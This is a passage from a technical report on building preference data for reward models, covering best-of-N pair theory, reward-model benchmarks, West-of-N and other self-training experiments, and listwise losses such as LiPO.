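The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores in a pair apart with a strength of 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the student's current score gap. If the student starts as a copy of the scoring model, the push is at first strongest on the pairs with the closest scores, which have the least reliable labels. In the autumn-leaves example, the scoring model puts A ahead of E by 3.5 and C ahead of D by 0.1, so the initial push would be 0.03 on the first pair and 0.48 on the second. The close pair would have about 16 times the effect, although by the scoring model's own estimate its label is hardly better than a coin toss.

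The problem is smaller for a policy at the start of DPO. The policy and its reference copy are then identical, so the DPO reward gap is zero and the gradient weight is 0.5 for every pair. The policy can therefore learn a lot from an easy pair before it, too, gets the pair right by a wide gap. But an easy pair often doesn't show which difference between the responses matters. Response A explains why leaves turn yellow and E explains why they fall, so a model trained on the pair can learn to prefer A from the topic alone.

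### The reward that best-of-N pairs teach

Pukdee and colleagues derive what a reward model learns from unlimited best-of-N pairs. They assume that some fixed reward ranks the candidates without error and that no two responses tie.

For a response y to a given prompt, let F(y) be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the share that score strictly lower. The difference between them is π(y), the probability of y itself. The probability that y is the best of N samples is

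P_best(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

The first term is the probability that all N samples score no higher than y. The second removes the cases in which they all score lower, which leaves the cases in which y comes first. The praise-line example is an instance of this formula. If all the responses with the line count as one, then F = 1 and F⁻ = 0.99, and the result is 1 − 0.99^N. The same reasoning from the other end gives the probability that y is the worst:

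P_worst(y) = (1 − F⁻(y))^N − (1 − F(y))^N.

The mathematics is simplest when the rejected response is a separate random sample from the policy. Take two responses, y and y′. The data contain "y beats y′" with a frequency proportional to P_best(y)π(y′), and the reverse with a frequency proportional to P_best(y′)π(y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies. The reward that fits the data is therefore

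r(y) = log[ P_best(y) / π(y) ] + a constant for the prompt.

If the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of N samples, P_worst(y) takes the place of π(y).

This learned reward always ranks responses in the same order as the reward that picked the winners. To show this, Pukdee and colleagues use the identity aᴺ − bᴺ = (a − b)(aᴺ⁻¹ + aᴺ⁻²b + … + bᴺ⁻¹). With a = F(y) and b = F⁻(y), the factor a − b equals π(y) and cancels, so

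P_best(y) / π(y) = F(y)ᴺ⁻¹ + F(y)ᴺ⁻²F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)ᴺ⁻¹.

A response with a higher original score has a higher F and F⁻. Every term in the sum has a positive sign, so the sum is higher too. A similar argument applies to the version with P_worst.

The learned reward preserves the order of the original scores but not the sizes of the gaps between them. When no single response is very common, the N terms are nearly equal, and the learned reward is roughly (N − 1) log F(y) plus a constant. It depends on N and on the response's percentile among the policy's samples, whatever the original score was. For example, the learned reward gives a response at the 90th percentile a 64% chance of being preferred to the median response at N = 2 and a 98% chance at N = 8, even if their original scores were almost equal.

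A larger N can therefore make the student more confident than its teacher, including about the teacher's mistakes. In the praise-line example, the reward learned at N = 2 gives a response with the line a 67% chance of beating a median response, and the reward learned at N = 8 gives it a 99% chance.

In practice, the best and worst responses come from the same candidate set, which complicates the theory. Within a set, the higher-scored response always wins, so the data never contain both "y beats y′" and the reverse. Training can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between their rewards, and no finite reward fits best. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the size of the scores is capped, the result still approaches the one from separate samples as N grows. The average squared difference between the two sets of reward gaps is at most c/(N − 1) when the rejected response is a random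 member of the set. For best-worst pairs, it shrinks exponentially with N.

### Wider margins but less variety

With limited data, a reward model only approximates this ideal reward, and it can get a pair wrong if its error is larger than the pair's margin, meaning the gap between the two ideal rewards. When the rejected response is a separate random sample, Pukdee and colleagues show that the margin is

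N log[ F(y) / F(y′) ] + a term that stays bounded as N grows.

Margins thus grow in proportion to N, which makes the correct order easier to learn. The margin between two responses grows faster when many of the policy's responses rank between them.

The drawback of a large N is that the comparisons become less varied. If the rejected response is a random sample, the same few top responses beat everything else, and the data contain little information about how the others compare. With best-worst pairs, the data converge on a single comparison between the best and worst responses.

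The paper measures variety with a quantity it calls connectivity, λ. For any two reward functions that the model could learn, it calculates how much their reward gaps differ, on average, over the training pairs, and divides this by the same average over the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. When it is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs.

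The paper's lower bounds allow connectivity to fall exponentially with N. The theory doesn't show that it must fall for best-worst pairs, because the upper bound for those pairs doesn't shrink as N grows. But measured connectivity did decline with N on both artificial and chat data.

A final theorem combines the two effects for the case with separately sampled rejected responses. With high probability, and for any threshold k > 0, the share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly is at least

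Pr( |log[F(y)/F(y′)]| ≥ k + M/N ) − D · C(n) / (N² k² λ).

The first term is the share of test pairs whose percentiles are clearly different. The second is a penalty for limited data, in which C(n) shrinks as the number of training pairs n grows, and M and D are constants. Raising N reduces the penalty through N² and increases it through λ. A higher N can help a lot when there are few training pairs, because the penalty is large, but it helps little when there are many, because the penalty is already small.

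Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N with more pairs when labels are easy to get. In the pipelines in this report, labels are easy to get and sampling responses often takes more compute than labelling them, so a small N is probably the better choice.

### Tests of the trade-off

The first test of the trade-off used artificial data with 16 possible responses and a known reward. With few training pairs, a larger N gave more accurate reward models. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did as well or better. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

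They then sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ranked them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The new reward model was a single trainable layer on top of a frozen copy of the Llama model. It reached the same accuracy with 2,048 pairs at N = 16 as with 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The N = 16 setup needs a quarter as many pairs but twice as many sampled responses (32,768 versus 16,384). With plenty of data, small and large N did about equally well, and N = 2 never did better than larger N, although it had on artificial data. Best-worst pairs were better than best-random pairs when data were scarce and similar when data were plentiful.

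In another experiment, the researchers made responses from a chosen band of scores more or less common in the candidate sets, using N = 4 and 512 pairs. Adding high-scoring responses lowered accuracy on both a safety dataset and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy most. Pukdee and colleagues explain the results on both datasets by the rule that margins are wider when more responses fall between the two being compared. On the safety data, for example, mediocre answers help separate harmful ones from acceptable ones.

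In the chat experiment, Skywork-Reward-V2 both ranked the training candidates and supplied the test labels. High accuracy therefore means that the new reward model reproduces Skywork's order, whether or not people would agree with it. In the theorems, too, the "true" reward is whatever ranks the candidates. In a real pipeline that is the scoring model, so a proof that best-of-N pairs preserve the "true" ranking means that they also preserve the scoring model's mistakes.

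These mistakes are common in the GSM8K data. Skywork-Reward-V2's scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially, and it scored many correct answers below incorrect ones to the same problem. The test set included only pairs in which the correct answer outscored the incorrect one by at least 2 points. This was reasonable for a study of how well a student copies a given reward, but it excluded the pairs on which copying Skywork would have been wrong.

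### How well reward models pick the best of several responses

How much selection helps depends on how well the reward model ranks the candidates. Older benchmarks test reward models on pairs, but several newer ones test whether they can pick the best response from a longer list, which is closer to how these pipelines use them.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on requests from real users, with responses from 14 language models. For each list of responses, a model passed only if it ranked the winner above every loser. Scores on lists were 17.5% lower on average than scores on ordinary pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best judge of helpfulness, chose correctly in 83.8% of pairs and 70.5% of lists. ArmoRM, a dedicated reward model, scored 78.7% and 63.6%. GPT-4 supplied the answer key but agreed with human annotators on only about 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs,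 so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the key.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, present four responses per prompt, of which usually one is right, so guessing scores 25%. The best model in their results was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 84.1%. Its results varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Score |
|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 98.4% |
| Safety | 96.7% |
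| Factual accuracy | 84.6% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% |
| Precise instructions, such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |

The errors are therefore concentrated in particular kinds of prompt. A reward model that tends to overlook violations of precise instructions in otherwise polished responses may well do so throughout the candidate set. A larger N would then give it more such responses to choose from.

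These results were still close to the state of the art a year later. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the same Skywork model at 84.1%, ahead of the other trained reward models it compares and of a system that scores responses against written criteria (82.3%). Written criteria can fix particular weaknesses. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a method that learns its criteria scores 81.9% on precise instructions, compared with 64.1% for Skywork, but 72.4% on safety, compared with Skywork's 96.7%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

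*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used a harder test. It generated four responses to each request in different styles, then rewrote the request so that only one style fitted. For example, the rewritten request might ask for a legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation suited to teenagers. The best of 24 reward-model set-ups picked the right response 49.3% of the time. The strongest dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 49.2% on this task and 70.0% when comparing two responses at a time. If its errors in comparing the right response with each of the other three were independent, it would have picked the right response only about 34% of the time (0.70³). Its errors therefore cluster, so when it undervalues the right response, it tends to rank several others above it. The benchmark measures fit to a requested style, not general quality, and language models wrote both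 the prompts and the responses.

Zhou and Li also measured a kind of random error. They gave each request in three wordings with the same meaning and checked whether the model ranked the four responses in the same order each time. The Skywork model did so in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a large general model that ranked all four responses at once, did so in 16%, although it was about as accurate. A training label can therefore depend on how the user phrased the prompt.

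All three benchmarks test whether a reward model can find the best response, but not the worst. They also count choosing the second-best response as an error, while a best-worst pair can still be in the right order when that happens. But the benchmarks mix responses from many models or in deliberately different styles, and samples from a single policy are often more alike and harder to rank.

There is some evidence that benchmark scores predict how well reward models perform on such samples. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from one language model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The average result correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The correlation was much weaker when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 produced similarly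 good policies, while some top-scoring ones helped little because they came from a different base model than the policy.

A judge can also be accurate on a fixed test but unable to tell a policy's own responses apart. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined eight groups of four responses from a policy late in training. A judge with 8 billion parameters had done well on a fixed set of test responses but gave nearly the same score to every response within each group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and produced a better policy. Eight groups is a small sample, but the problem is serious for best-worst selection, which picks the highest-scoring response even if its lead is tiny. RewardBench 2 has a section on a similar problem, using questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".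 If a scoring model slightly prefers "red" to "green", best-worst selection can turn that preference into a training pair.

A developer can reduce this risk by discarding candidate sets in which the best and worst scores are close. Filtering by the score itself is less safe, because Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used reward models to select the top-scoring share of a pool of responses to many prompts. The model that was most accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt selected a lower-rated set than a model also trained to match each prompt's average rating.

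## Experiments that retrain a reward model on its own rankings

Pace and colleagues built West-of-N to test whether a reward model can improve by training on rankings from a reward model, and in their experiments it did. The retrained models predicted human choices slightly better and were clearly better at picking good responses from the policy's own samples. Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, and part of the gain probably comes from the type of reward model that Pace and colleagues used as the teacher.

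### How West-of-N works

The method starts with half of a preference dataset and a policy fine-tuned on good responses. The researchers train a teacher model on that half to compare two responses side by side. For each prompt in the other half, they set aside the existing responses and label, sample 64 new responses from the policy at a temperature of 0.7, and find the pair on which the teacher is most confident.

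A knockout tournament with two brackets selects the preference pair from 64 responses without comparing every pair. The first round pairs the responses at random. Winners then meet winners and losers meet losers until each bracket has one response left, which takes 94 comparisons in total. The response left in the winners' bracket becomes the chosen response, and the one left in the losers' bracket becomes the rejected response.

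Besides filtering by the teacher's confidence, the researchers can drop pairs whose responses have a low probability under the policy, which keeps the data close to what the policy normally generates. They then train a new reward model, the student, on equal numbers of original and synthetic pairs. The student scores each response individually, as the subsequent reinforcement learning requires.

Pace and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and UltraFeedback. They used T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) for the first two datasets and Gemma 2B for the third. The comparisons in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so only the first two datasets have human labels.

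### A guarantee that depends on the largest error

The paper includes a theorem about the accuracy of the selected pairs. Let P(A ≻ B) be the teacher's probability that A is better than B, and P*(A ≻ B) the true probability that people prefer A. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, for any prompt and any pair of responses. Then, as N grows without limit,

P*(best ≻ worst) ≥ 1 − 2ε.

The proof has three steps:

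1. The selected pair is the one on which the teacher is most confident. With enough samples, the teacher is at least as confident about it as about any other pair.
2. Take a pair whose true order is certain, so that P* = 1. The teacher gives this pair a probability of at least 1 − ε, so it gives the selected pair at least 1 − ε too.
3. The true probability for the selected pair is at most ε below the teacher's, so it is at least 1 − 2ε.

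The guarantee assumes that one error limit, ε, covers every pair, so a single large error can make it useless. Suppose a teacher is within 0.02 of the truth on all ordinary pairs, which would guarantee 96% correct labels, but gives any response that opens by praising the user's question a 99% chance of beating any response that doesn't. If people would prefer one such response only 10% of the time, the teacher's error on that pair is 0.89. Because ε has to cover this pair too, the guaranteed accuracy becomes 1 − 1.78, which is below zero and rules nothing out. Even at ε = 0.25, the guaranteed accuracy is only 50%, no better than chance.

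The teacher for Reddit summaries was right on 72.5% of held-out comparisons, but a teacher's average accuracy doesn't set an upper bound on its worst error.

The proof uses the teacher's error on only two pairs, the selected pair and the pair whose order is certain. Overconfidence on the selected pair is the greater danger, because choosing the most confident of thousands of pairs favours those on which the teacher is overconfident. If the teacher misjudges a rare kind of response, a larger N makes this more likely because the candidate set is more likely to contain one. A developer could estimate the size of the problem by asking people to compare the two responses in each of a few hundred selected pairs.

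The other assumption, that everyone would agree on the order of at least one pair, is milder. If people agreed on the clearest pair only 95% of the time, the bound would be 0.95 − 2ε. A policy sampled often enough will sometimes produce nonsense that nobody prefers to a good answer, so agreement on the clearest pair is probably close to 100%.

### What West-of-N achieved

Pace and colleagues compared several ways of choosing synthetic pairs of Reddit summaries. They measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons and on the subset with high-confidence labels. They then used each model to select the best of 64 new summaries from the policy, and a separate judge compared that summary with one ordinary sample.

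| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy on high-confidence labels | Win rate of best-of-64 pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| + two samples, labelled by the teacher | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| + best response and a random one | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| + best and worst responses | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training, in which the teacher labels two random samples, slightly lowered accuracy. Pairing the best response with a random one lowered accuracy further. The responses picked by the model trained on those pairs won slightly more often, but the 1.8-point difference could be chance with 1,000 test prompts. Pairing the best response with the worst improved every measure and raised the win rate by 5.2 points, more than three times the standard error of that gain.

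The labels also seemed to improve as N rose. GPT-4 agreed with a growing share of them, eventually a larger share than for the high-confidence human labels. Filtering by the teacher's confidence further improved both accuracy and the quality of the picks. Filtering by the policy's own probabilities helped accuracy less but led to better picks.

West-of-N worked better with more accurate teachers. Gains were smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the teacher was right only 66.9% of the time. Adding West-of-N pairs gave similar results whether the original labels came from a language model or from humans.

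West-of-N helped at least as much as adding the other half of the human comparisons. It raised accuracy by up to about 2.3 points, whereas earlier work on summarization had found that doubling the human data adds about one point. Both versions used the same additional prompts, so the comparison is fairly clean. But the human comparisons used responses from other models, while the synthetic pairs used the policy's own responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a synthetic label is as useful as a human one. Testing that would require people to compare the policy's responses too.

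In an iterated version, each new reward model ranked responses to train the next, and the new responses came from the policy after reinforcement learning. The training data kept equal shares of human and synthetic pairs. The later reward models lost some of the accuracy gain on human comparisons but got better at picking the best of the policy's responses.

The win rates in the table come from a smaller T5 model trained on the held-out human comparisons. This judge shared no training examples with the teacher or the student, but its labels came from the same annotation project. If those annotators liked long summaries too much, all three models could have learned the same bias. GPT-4, used as a second judge, preferred summaries from a policy trained with the West-of-N reward model to those from a policy whose reward model was trained on all the human comparisons.

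Pace and colleagues expected quality to fall once N was large enough for selection to exploit the teacher's mistakes, but they saw no decline up to N = 64. This is reassuring about severe failures but is weaker evidence about biases, which can spread while label accuracy rises and which the judge may share.

### What the gain consists of

Much of the accuracy gain may come from distillation, with the student copying a better model. After training on half of the human comparisons, a reward model that scored summaries one at a time reached 70.9% accuracy, while a teacher that compared them side by side reached 72.5%. The student also reached 72.5% with West-of-N. Pace and colleagues found that a side-by-side teacher led to larger gains than one that scored responses one at a time.

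Labels on random pairs lowered accuracy, even though the paper's default settings imply that the same type of teacher produced them. This suggests that copying the teacher is not enough to improve the student. The format of the labels may explain the drop. They recorded only which response won, so the teacher's near-ties counted as much as its confident choices. Keeping only confident pairs avoids that problem. Training on the teacher's probabilities might avoid it too, and would be a useful comparison.

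Distillation explains less of the improvement in picking the policy's best responses. In the iterated version, the reward models became less accurate on human comparisons while their picks improved, so the two measures capture different skills. The human comparisons contained summaries that the policy was very unlikely to write. A reward model trained only on them had to extrapolate when it scored the policy's summaries, whereas West-of-N trained the student on the policy's summaries directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) addresses the same mismatch between training data and policy outputs. It retrains the reward model on the policy's outputs because reinforcement learning changes them, for example by making them longer.

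This explanation doesn't require any new information about human preferences. The teacher could already rank the policy's responses, and the student learned from those rankings. The test also suited the student, which had trained on the best and worst of 64 samples and then had to find the best of another 64. Comparing the student's picks with the teacher's would separate these effects. If the teacher's picks were just as good, the gain would be distillation.

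### Attempts to repeat the gain

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) reran West-of-N as a baseline for their own method, which asks a language model to improve or worsen a given response. They added the West-of-N synthetic pairs to a full set of original comparisons and trained four reward models. On Reddit summaries, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point for all four models, and Gemma 2B went from 70.69% to 70.70%. On a question-answering dataset, accuracy fell by about two to three points for three of the models. On UltraFeedback, the changes ranged from a gain of 8.6 points to a loss of 2.3.

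Most of these changes could be due to chance. Nearly all the accuracies in the paper are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used only 256 pairs, and the standard error would then be almost three points. The experiment also left out what seems to matter most in West-of-N, which is sampling responses from the policy that the reward model will later score. A large model, PaLM 2-L, generated the synthetic data instead, and the main test measured accuracy only on existing comparisons.

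In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested best-worst training with the same model as teacher and student. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which scores each response separately. During reinforcement learning, they sampled 16 responses to each prompt, scored them with the model, and trained it on the responses it had scored highest and lowest. The model's average on six benchmarks was 76.0 before training, and afterwards it was 76.0 with one policy and 76.1 with another.

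The result fits the distillation account, since this model had no better type of model to copy. It is a weaker test of the on-policy account, because the benchmarks use fixed sets of responses. The starting model was also strong, so it had less room to improve.

Wang and colleagues blame pairs with no real difference in quality. In one example, a prompt asked for the topic of a passage about early colour films. The highest-scored answer was "Color motion-picture photography", at 7.72, and the lowest-scored was "Color cinematography", at 7.47. Both are correct, but best-worst training widens the gap between their scores, and the model can do that only by learning to prefer one wording over the other.

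The paper's own method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Training raises the scores of responses above this average, lowers the scores of those below it, and ignores those too close to the average to classify. In the example, the predicted average was 5.38, so SAVE treated both answers as good instead of treating one as preferred and the other as rejected. Without new human labels, SAVE raised the benchmark average to 76.7 with one policy and 77.3 with the other, compared with 76.4 for further training on existing labelled data.

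SAVE shows that a reward model can improve a little by training on its own scores, without a better teacher. The improved reward model also produced a better policy. On a set of difficult prompts judged by GPT-4.1-mini, the policy trained with it had a win rate of 33.9%, compared with 30.2% for one trained with the original.

### Starting with few human labels

Self-training has produced much larger gains when the first reward model was trained on few human comparisons. In these experiments, the reward model labels existing pairs of responses instead of ranking new samples, and pairs are selected by confidence instead of by taking the best and worst of N responses.

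He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, collected 700,000 comparisons from public datasets and hid most of the labels. They trained a reward model on the remaining labels, used it to label the hidden pairs, and kept the labels it gave a probability of at least 80%. They then trained again on the original and new labels together. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, started with 15% of the labels. In early rounds, they kept pairs in which the model rated one answer good and the other bad, and in later rounds they kept any pair with a large gap between the two ratings.

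| Experiment | Labels at the start | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, RewardBench | 1/16 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| He and colleagues, Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 1/4 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, dialogue | 15% | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, summaries | 15% | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
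| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, Stack Overflow | 15% | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

The starting models were often poor. An accuracy of 56.9%, for example, is barely better than chance. Some of the improvement may also come simply from more training, since each round gives the model more examples and updates. Self-training added only 1.8 points on Stack Overflow, where the first model already did as well as one trained on all the labels. He et al. likewise found that starting Llama 3 8B with a quarter of the labels left little room for improvement.

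With 60% of the human labels, self-training took Llama 3 8B to 71.8% on dialogue, compared with 70.5% for training on every human label. This result is harder to attribute to a weak starting model. The setting is closer to that of West-of-N, and the gain is similar in size.

Average scores can hide biases that self-training makes worse. He and colleagues also applied their method to PairRM, a small ready-made reward model, without any labels. Its average on RewardBench rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, mostly because its safety score more than doubled. But its score on "Chat Hard" fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers note that correct answers tend to be longer in the ordinary chat section and shorter in the hard one. A growing preference for long answers would produce this drop, although the scores alone can't prove that it did.

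Llama 3 8B's score on the same section instead rose from 40.8% to 59.2%, so a model that is usually wrong about one kind of comparison can still improve on it by self-training. Better general judgement, learned from other kinds of comparison, may have outweighed the wrong labels.

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, provided that the model's confident labels are right more than half the time. That condition is too weak, because a model that is right 70% of the time can get worse if it trains on labels that are right 55% of the time. In their experiments, Llama 2 13B lost accuracy on UltraFeedback in the second round.

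Gains also tend to shrink with each round. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which trains models to judge responses about images, the average improvement was 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later round. Several recent methods are designed to stop errors from building up. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a reward model that explains its choices, and filters out unreliable labels and poor explanations. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines the model's current label for each pair with the average of its earlier ones. Averaging helps with errors that vary between rounds, but it would not remove a steady preference for long answers.

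### Where new human labels entered

None of the methods so far trained on new human labels after the first reward model, but human judgement still had some influence through validation. Pace and colleagues used held-out results to set their filters and choose which version of each reward model to keep, and Huang and colleagues tuned their confidence thresholds by checking the reward model's performance. These checks can help developers avoid self-training settings that fail, but they require held-out human comparisons.

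*PerSPL* (2026), a method for reward models that adapt to individual users, recalibrates the model's scores after each pass through the data, using only existing human-labelled comparisons. It also restarts the reward model from random weights before each round, so errors can carry over only through the labels.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* collected new human labels in eight rounds. In each round, the team tested the current reward model on human-verified comparisons and searched a pool of unverified pairs for ones similar to its mistakes. The team retrieved eight similar pairs for each comparison the model got wrong, and two for each one it got right with 75% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. Annotators kept adding to the human-verified set, using search engines and other tools to check facts and code.

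An ablation of the first round compared ways of selecting extra training pairs. Selection by language models without human examples raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while selection by annotators raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the models alone. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure with outside tools raised it by 3.2.

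The second stage used no human annotators. The team used reward models to check millions of public pairs that already had labels. One of these models was trained only on human-verified comparisons. About 5 million pairs passed without further labelling because this model and either the main reward model or the language-model judges agreed with the existing label.

Using a reward model to check an existing label differs from West-of-N because the label is a second source of evidence. Suppose the public labels are right 70% of the time, the reward model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the labels and the reward model share biases, which is likely when similar language models produced the public labels.

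The Skywork team also tried training on the roughly 14 million pairs that the process had rejected, with their labels reversed. In the example above, a reversed label would be right only about 63% of the time, but adding such pairs still raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Labels overturned by reward models and language models were therefore useful at scale, though people had first spent eight rounds finding and correcting the reward model's mistakes.

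## Experiments that train a language model on ranked lists

A policy usually learns more from several scored responses per prompt than from one pair. Most of the extra benefit seems to come from adding more rejected responses and from how the training loss weights the comparisons. Using the complete order of the responses adds little. The gains also tend to be smaller or less consistent when measured by independent judges than when measured by the scoring models that produced the rankings.

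### How LiPO trains on a list

In *LiPO*, Liu and colleagues compared seven losses on the same ranked lists. Their main policy had 770 million parameters, and their scoring model, which compared two responses at a time, had 11 billion. The scoring model was as accurate on Reddit summaries as the side-by-side model in SLiC-HF, and it matched held-out human choices 69.75% of the time on Anthropic's dialogues. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from the fine-tuned starting policy and had the scoring model compare every pair. A response's label, ψ, is its average probability of winning against all eight responses, with its chance against itself set at 50%.

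All the losses use the DPO reward, with β = 0.05, as the policy's own score, s, for a response.

The **pairwise logistic loss** is DPO applied to every pair in the list:

Σ log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), summed over all pairs with ψᵢ > ψⱼ.

All the pairs count equally.

The **list-likelihood loss** treats the order as a series of choices. Someone picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. If s₁ is the policy's score for the response with the highest label, s₂ for the next, and so on down to s_K, the loss is

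−log ∏ₖ [ e^(sₖ) / (e^(sₖ) + … + e^(s_K)) ].

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to ranked lists. When the policy scores three responses equally, for example, the model gives each possible order a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The loss depends on the order of the labels but not on their values.

The **lambda loss**, which gives LiPO-λ its name, is the pairwise loss with a weight on each pair:

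Σ Δᵢⱼ log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), where Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/Dᵢ − 1/Dⱼ|.

Here Gᵢ = 2^ψᵢ − 1 and Dᵢ = log(1 + τᵢ), where τᵢ is the response's position in the list sorted by the policy's current scores. The formula comes from research on search engines, where mistakes near the top of the results matter most. A pair gets a large weight if the two responses have labels that are far apart and the policy currently ranks one of them near the top.

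Take three responses from the autumn-leaves example: A, the long accurate answer (2.1), B, the short accurate one (1.8), and E, the answer about why leaves fall (−1.4). By the Bradley-Terry formula, A beats B with probability 0.57 and E with probability 0.97, while B beats E with probability 0.96. The labels are then 0.68 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.19 for E. Suppose the policy currently ranks E first, A second and B third. With logarithms to base 2, the weight for A and E is

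|G_A − G_E| = |0.60 − 0.14| = 0.46

|1/D_A − 1/D_E| = |0.63 − 1| = 0.37

Δ = 0.46 × 0.37 = 0.17.

The same calculation gives 0.20 for B and E and 0.008 for A and B. The comparison between A and E therefore has more than 20 times the weight of the one between A and B.

If most readers would prefer B, the wrong label on this close pair does little damage because the loss gives it a small weight. But the loss gives pairs with a wide score gap a large weight even when the scoring model ranks them wrongly, so it doesn't reduce the effect of confident errors.

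### What the lists added in LiPO

The table shows how often the small policy's outputs beat the dataset's reference responses. The independent judge was PaLM 2-L-IT, a large Google model prompted with a few worked examples and not trained on the human comparisons used to train the scoring model.

| Loss | Summaries, scoring model | Summaries, judge | Dialogue, scoring model | Dialogue, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
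| Squared error on each label | 49.43% | 39.94% | 57.55% | 21.97% |
| Pairwise hinge (as in SLiC-HF) | 87.23% | 67.16% | 89.68% | 42.07% |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.52% | 67.09% | 91.11% | 44.80% |
| List likelihood | 88.27% | 67.13% | 90.61% | 43.25% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60% | 68.26% | 92.60% | 47.90% |

List likelihood did no better than DPO on all pairs, so treating the ranking as a whole does not by itself improve a loss. LiPO-λ led on every measure. In the judge's evaluations, it beat DPO by 3.1 points on dialogue, well outside the margin of error, but by only 1.2 points on summaries, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

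Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. Three raters compared each set of anonymized outputs from three policies. On summaries, they chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, DPO 19% and list likelihood 16%. On dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the list on the summary task. Most losses produced better policies when the list grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably up to the longest lists. A longer list has both more responses and a longer ranking, so this test doesn't separate their effects. In a second, more specific ablation, replacing either part of the lambda weight with a constant made the policy worse on both tasks, which suggests that the sizes of the label gaps contain useful information that the order alone lacks.

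LiPO-λ may also help when people rank the replies. On OpenAssistant, a set of conversations in which volunteers ranked the replies, the researchers trained on about 2,600 prompts with three replies each and used no scoring model. The win rates, as scored by the judge, were 27.10% for LiPO-λ, 25.48% for DPO and 23.54% for list likelihood. The three losses came in the same order as on dialogue, but the validation set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

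### Later methods with several responses per prompt

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) studied the length of the ranking separately from the number of responses. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2 and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on different parts of the resulting ranking. Their best loss came from the Mallows model, in which the chance of choosing a response depends on its position in an underlying ranking, not on the size of score gaps. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained policies against GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

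| Training data per prompt | Loss | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Seven pairs (from the top two of five) | DPO | 38.5% | 33.0% |
| One pair | Mallows | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Best of five | Mallows | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Top two of five, in order | Mallows | 53.0% | 42.0% |
| Top three of five, in order | Mallows | 52.6% | 41.1% |
| Full order of five | Mallows | 51.1% | 39.9% |

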